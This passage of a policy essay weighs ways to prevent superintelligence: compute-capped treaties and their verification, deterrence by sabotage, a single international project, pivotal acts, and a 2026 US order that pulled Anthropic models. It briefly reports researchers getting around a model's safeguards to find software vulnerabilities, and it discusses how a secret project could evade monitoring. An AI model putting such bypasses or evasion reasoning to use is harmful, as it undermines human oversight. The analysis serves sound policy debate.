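In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders-Casar bill. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times the permitted amount, so the ban would cover new models no more capable than some that people already use.

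Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Police and intelligence agencies would search for chips already sold, and officials would track new ones from the few factories that make them. An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second during training, and developers get perhaps half of that in practice. Someone who secretly used the largest unmonitored cluster would therefore need

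$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 0.5 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about four years, to reach the limit.

That margin would shrink quickly if research continued. The lowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites is a threefold gain each year. Even at that rate, after two years the hidden cluster could match the same model in a little over five months. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance. Inspectors can count chips, but an algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and notebooks. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, spies and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research.

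Detecting a secret project would depend partly on whether its researchers think the ban is right, because those who do are more likely to report it. A norm against superscale AI therefore makes the law easier to enforce. Suppose a project needs 200 specialists, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it is 18%. But a government can keep the chance of a report very low, as the Soviet Union did with the tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme.

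On paper, the treaty closes all three gaps. Members would sanction countries that stayed out, and could go further to disrupt a project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. Aguirre proposes a similar system under an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could lower the limit on computing as algorithms improved, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stop, the next-closest country will catch up within a couple of years, so wide membership matters.

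The treaty also needs a lot of consent. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. A president could instead sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it. Both governments would have to let the other's inspectors into sensitive sites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He suggests that if governments did not trust the monitoring of working chips, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. That would be easier to check, but people would lose the use of existing models.

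American courts might also object to the limits on research, because the First Amendment protects publication. The government already classifies some nuclear research, but enforcing secrecy on the press is harder. In 1979 it obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

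Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and openness, and expect leaders to go further once they understand the danger. The treaty therefore cannot replace persuasion, because someone has to persuade at least two governments before inspections can begin.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, look for a form of restraint that needs less agreement. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. They also think a treaty that nobody could verify would fail, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

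Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. Rivals might first spy, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack data centres with malware and, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists by default, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

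Deterrence would close part of the incentive gap, because a project that rivals will destroy is worth little. It can work without parliamentary approval or a popular movement, as long as a few officials in each government are willing to attack and believe the other side is willing too. Of the main proposals, it depends least on norms.

As *Against racing to AGI* points out, deterrence works only if every government believes that pressing ahead with AI development carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. Sabotage might also do too little damage, or provoke retaliation that ends in nuclear war. Deterrence will probably not last if hardware and algorithms keep improving, because smaller projects will become dangerous, but it could give researchers more time to work on safety.

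Detection is another weakness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government that cannot tell how far its rival has got might strike too late, or bomb a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. If so, successful deterrence would produce something like the treaty.

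Deterrence is also not meant to prevent superscale AI permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff is not meant to last for decades. A state would attack because it feared a rival's lead or an accident. If two governments advanced at the same pace and neither worried much about losing control, neither would have a strong reason to attack, and they could reach superscale AI together. Whether they worried would depend on what their scientists and advisers had persuaded them of.

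### A single project

Governments could also end the race by allowing only one advanced AI project in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a national version, in which the United States would gather its chips and best researchers in a desert compound and try to build superintelligence first. They object that China could see the compound by satellite and would act before the project succeeded. In the international version, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, many countries would own the project together and nobody else could do the same work.

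An international monopoly would close the coverage gap if the participating governments shut down every other project, and it would remove the commercial reason to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team with no competitors has no reason to cut corners on safety. But a monopoly prevents superscale AI only if its governors decide not to build it. Only one decision-maker would have to keep abstaining, instead of ten or more, but it would have the best staff and equipment in the world. Scher and colleagues would accept a globally monitored project only as a possible way to end the halt they propose, once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems.

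Governments considered a monopoly of this kind in 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. It would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. An international AI monopoly would need more consent than any other proposal, because countries that are behind will ask who controls the project until they become equal partners, and companies would have to give up the business they were founded to build.

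### A decisive act or a shared process

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once argued that consent on this scale would not come in time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected several other groups to become able to destroy the world with AI within about two years of the first. One of the first groups to have AGI would therefore have to use it, before more groups caught up, for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI. He meant this to illustrate the power required rather than as a plan, and he did not think anyone knew how to build an AI that could do it safely.

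Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, answered this kind of reasoning in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepted that the world might need a way to stop dangerous AI projects, but thought it a fallacy to infer that one group must impose this on the rest. A company that planned to shut down its competitors by force would frighten them and lose the trust of governments, and its employees would have trouble trusting one another with such power. Critch thought it safer and more feasible for many institutions to achieve the same outcome through a process people could regard as legitimate.

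The stylised example supports Critch's worry about competitors. Suppose a rival that builds alone would also shut the actor down, a further loss of 150 for the actor. Holding back is then more dangerous, so at a 30% risk of catastrophe the actor will tolerate at most a 0.2 chance of a rival building, down from 0.4. A plan to stop the race by force can therefore make the race harder to stop. Such a plan also cannot prevent superscale AI altogether, because somebody would first have to build an extremely powerful system to carry it out.

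Yudkowsky's doubts about a distributed process are harder to dismiss. The talks on autonomous weapons were distributed and widely regarded as legitimate, but after more than a decade they had not produced a binding rule. Critch's process would have to work much faster and against stronger commercial interests.

The two positions have since moved closer on who should act. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for governments to halt large training runs worldwide, track all GPUs sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He and Nate Soares also called for an international ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is still a plan to use force if necessary, but states would use it openly under an agreement, and no company would need to build a superhuman system first.

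### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general case for global enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to prevent crimes or to solve problems that require every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would act destructively.

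Bostrom imagines what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. Persuasion could not have made such a world safe. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people, and persuading 99.9% of them not to would leave eight who would still try. Only policing that caught nearly all of these people before they acted would be enough. Bostrom describes one version, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that computers and officials monitor. He does not recommend building it now, and he warns that a system able to stop every plot could also support a permanent tyranny.

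Two of his other scenarios involve fewer people. In one, a few powerful states each have a strong incentive to strike first. In the other, the makers of a technology with a hidden danger cause a disaster by accident. Superscale AI is currently much more like these two than the easy bomb, because only companies and states with vast resources could build it. Controlling it requires cooperation between governments and oversight of large data centres, but not surveillance of everyone. If algorithms kept improving until a few chips were enough, preventing it could require something like Bostrom's surveillance. Enforcement is therefore much less intrusive if it starts early.

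The hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom does not claim to have proved that the urn contains a black ball. Someone who thinks AI will remain controllable can accept his whole argument and still oppose a ban. But he shows why the narrow reading becomes less plausible as a dangerous technology gets cheaper, since a norm then has to persuade more people, without exception.

### Nineteen days in June

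A government can act against an AI company quickly if it wants to, as the United States showed in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

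One week later, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

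The department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a company without the usual public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The legal basis was uncertain because export controls have not traditionally covered people abroad who use American software over the internet. A Harvard Law Review essay also casts doubt on whether the controls fit an order aimed at the models themselves. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

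The order also influenced OpenAI, which had not received one. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic had made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes Trump, but its account of the incentive is plausible, because OpenAI had just seen what might happen to a company that refused.

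These events weaken premise 4, the claim that norms and institutions change more slowly than AI does. The models were withdrawn three days after their release, while the landmine treaty came into force seven years after the campaign for it began. An institution that already has the power it needs can move faster than a company can build its next model. Passing a new law would still be slow, and according to Just Security, a mandatory permit system would need either an existing statute or a new one.

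But the government only restricted who could use the models. It did not tell Anthropic to stop training or to delete anything, and it took no similar action against Chinese companies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government has even fewer options for open-weight models, because export controls on them work only at certain chokepoints, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Being able to shut off one American company's models therefore does very little to close the coverage gap.

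The June order also shows that governments can impose hard measures without a norm against building. No popular movement demanded the order, and the administration that issued it opposed slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix a dangerous flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was minor. The company was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Officials used their power for purposes they already had, and stopped when Anthropic had satisfied them. For officials to use the same power against superscale AI, they would have to want to prevent it, and so would their successors. Public support is one of the few things that could keep several administrations to the same policy.

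### What enforcement costs

Critics of the June order worry about the power it gives a president. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a release can extract concessions from the company, at first for the public good and later to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. The danger is greater because the rules are secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported in mid-October that the government had still not published its framework.

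Some critics want clearer rules rather than none. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts security reviews before release as reasonable and suggests publishing the thresholds while keeping the tests classified. For decades, encryption export rules published their thresholds as key lengths. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government give Congress a written finding of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours of an emergency order. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. These safeguards would make abuse harder and might make the public more willing to accept enforcement.

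A worldwide ban raises larger worries about surveillance. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse systems for tracking chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superscale AI to be controllable. People who expect its makers to lose control don't need the argument, since they already see extinction as the alternative to surveillance. But people who think superintelligence is far off or impossible have reason to reject both arguments, because they would be accepting surveillance to prevent something they don't expect.

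The benefits lost to a halt could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, but that building it now carries a 10% risk of extinction, a figure Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts. Among the 8 billion people alive today, that risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 13 years. On these assumptions, a halt that removed the risk would save more lives than it lost if it lasted ten years, but not if it lasted several decades, unless one also counts future generations. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the halt could last about 130 years before it lost more lives than it saved. Scher and colleagues would reduce the loss by allowing existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

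Rules can also stay in force after they are no longer needed. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, warns that licensing may end up protecting established companies, which can afford lawyers and inspections that newcomers cannot. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt once researchers had solved alignment problems consistently for several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. People could disagree about whether those conditions had been met, and inspectors, like established companies, may come to depend on the rules staying in place.

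An automatic expiry date would force governments to reconsider, but it would also give developers a regular chance to defeat the ban. Congress has renewed its restriction on embryo editing every year since 2015, so a temporary rule can last when few people lose by it. A ban on superscale AI would have much richer opponents than the embryo rule does. Even a permanent rule needs continuing support. The United States added the prohibition of alcohol to its Constitution in 1919 and enforced it with federal agents and prison sentences, but enough voters turned against it for the states to repeal it in 1933.
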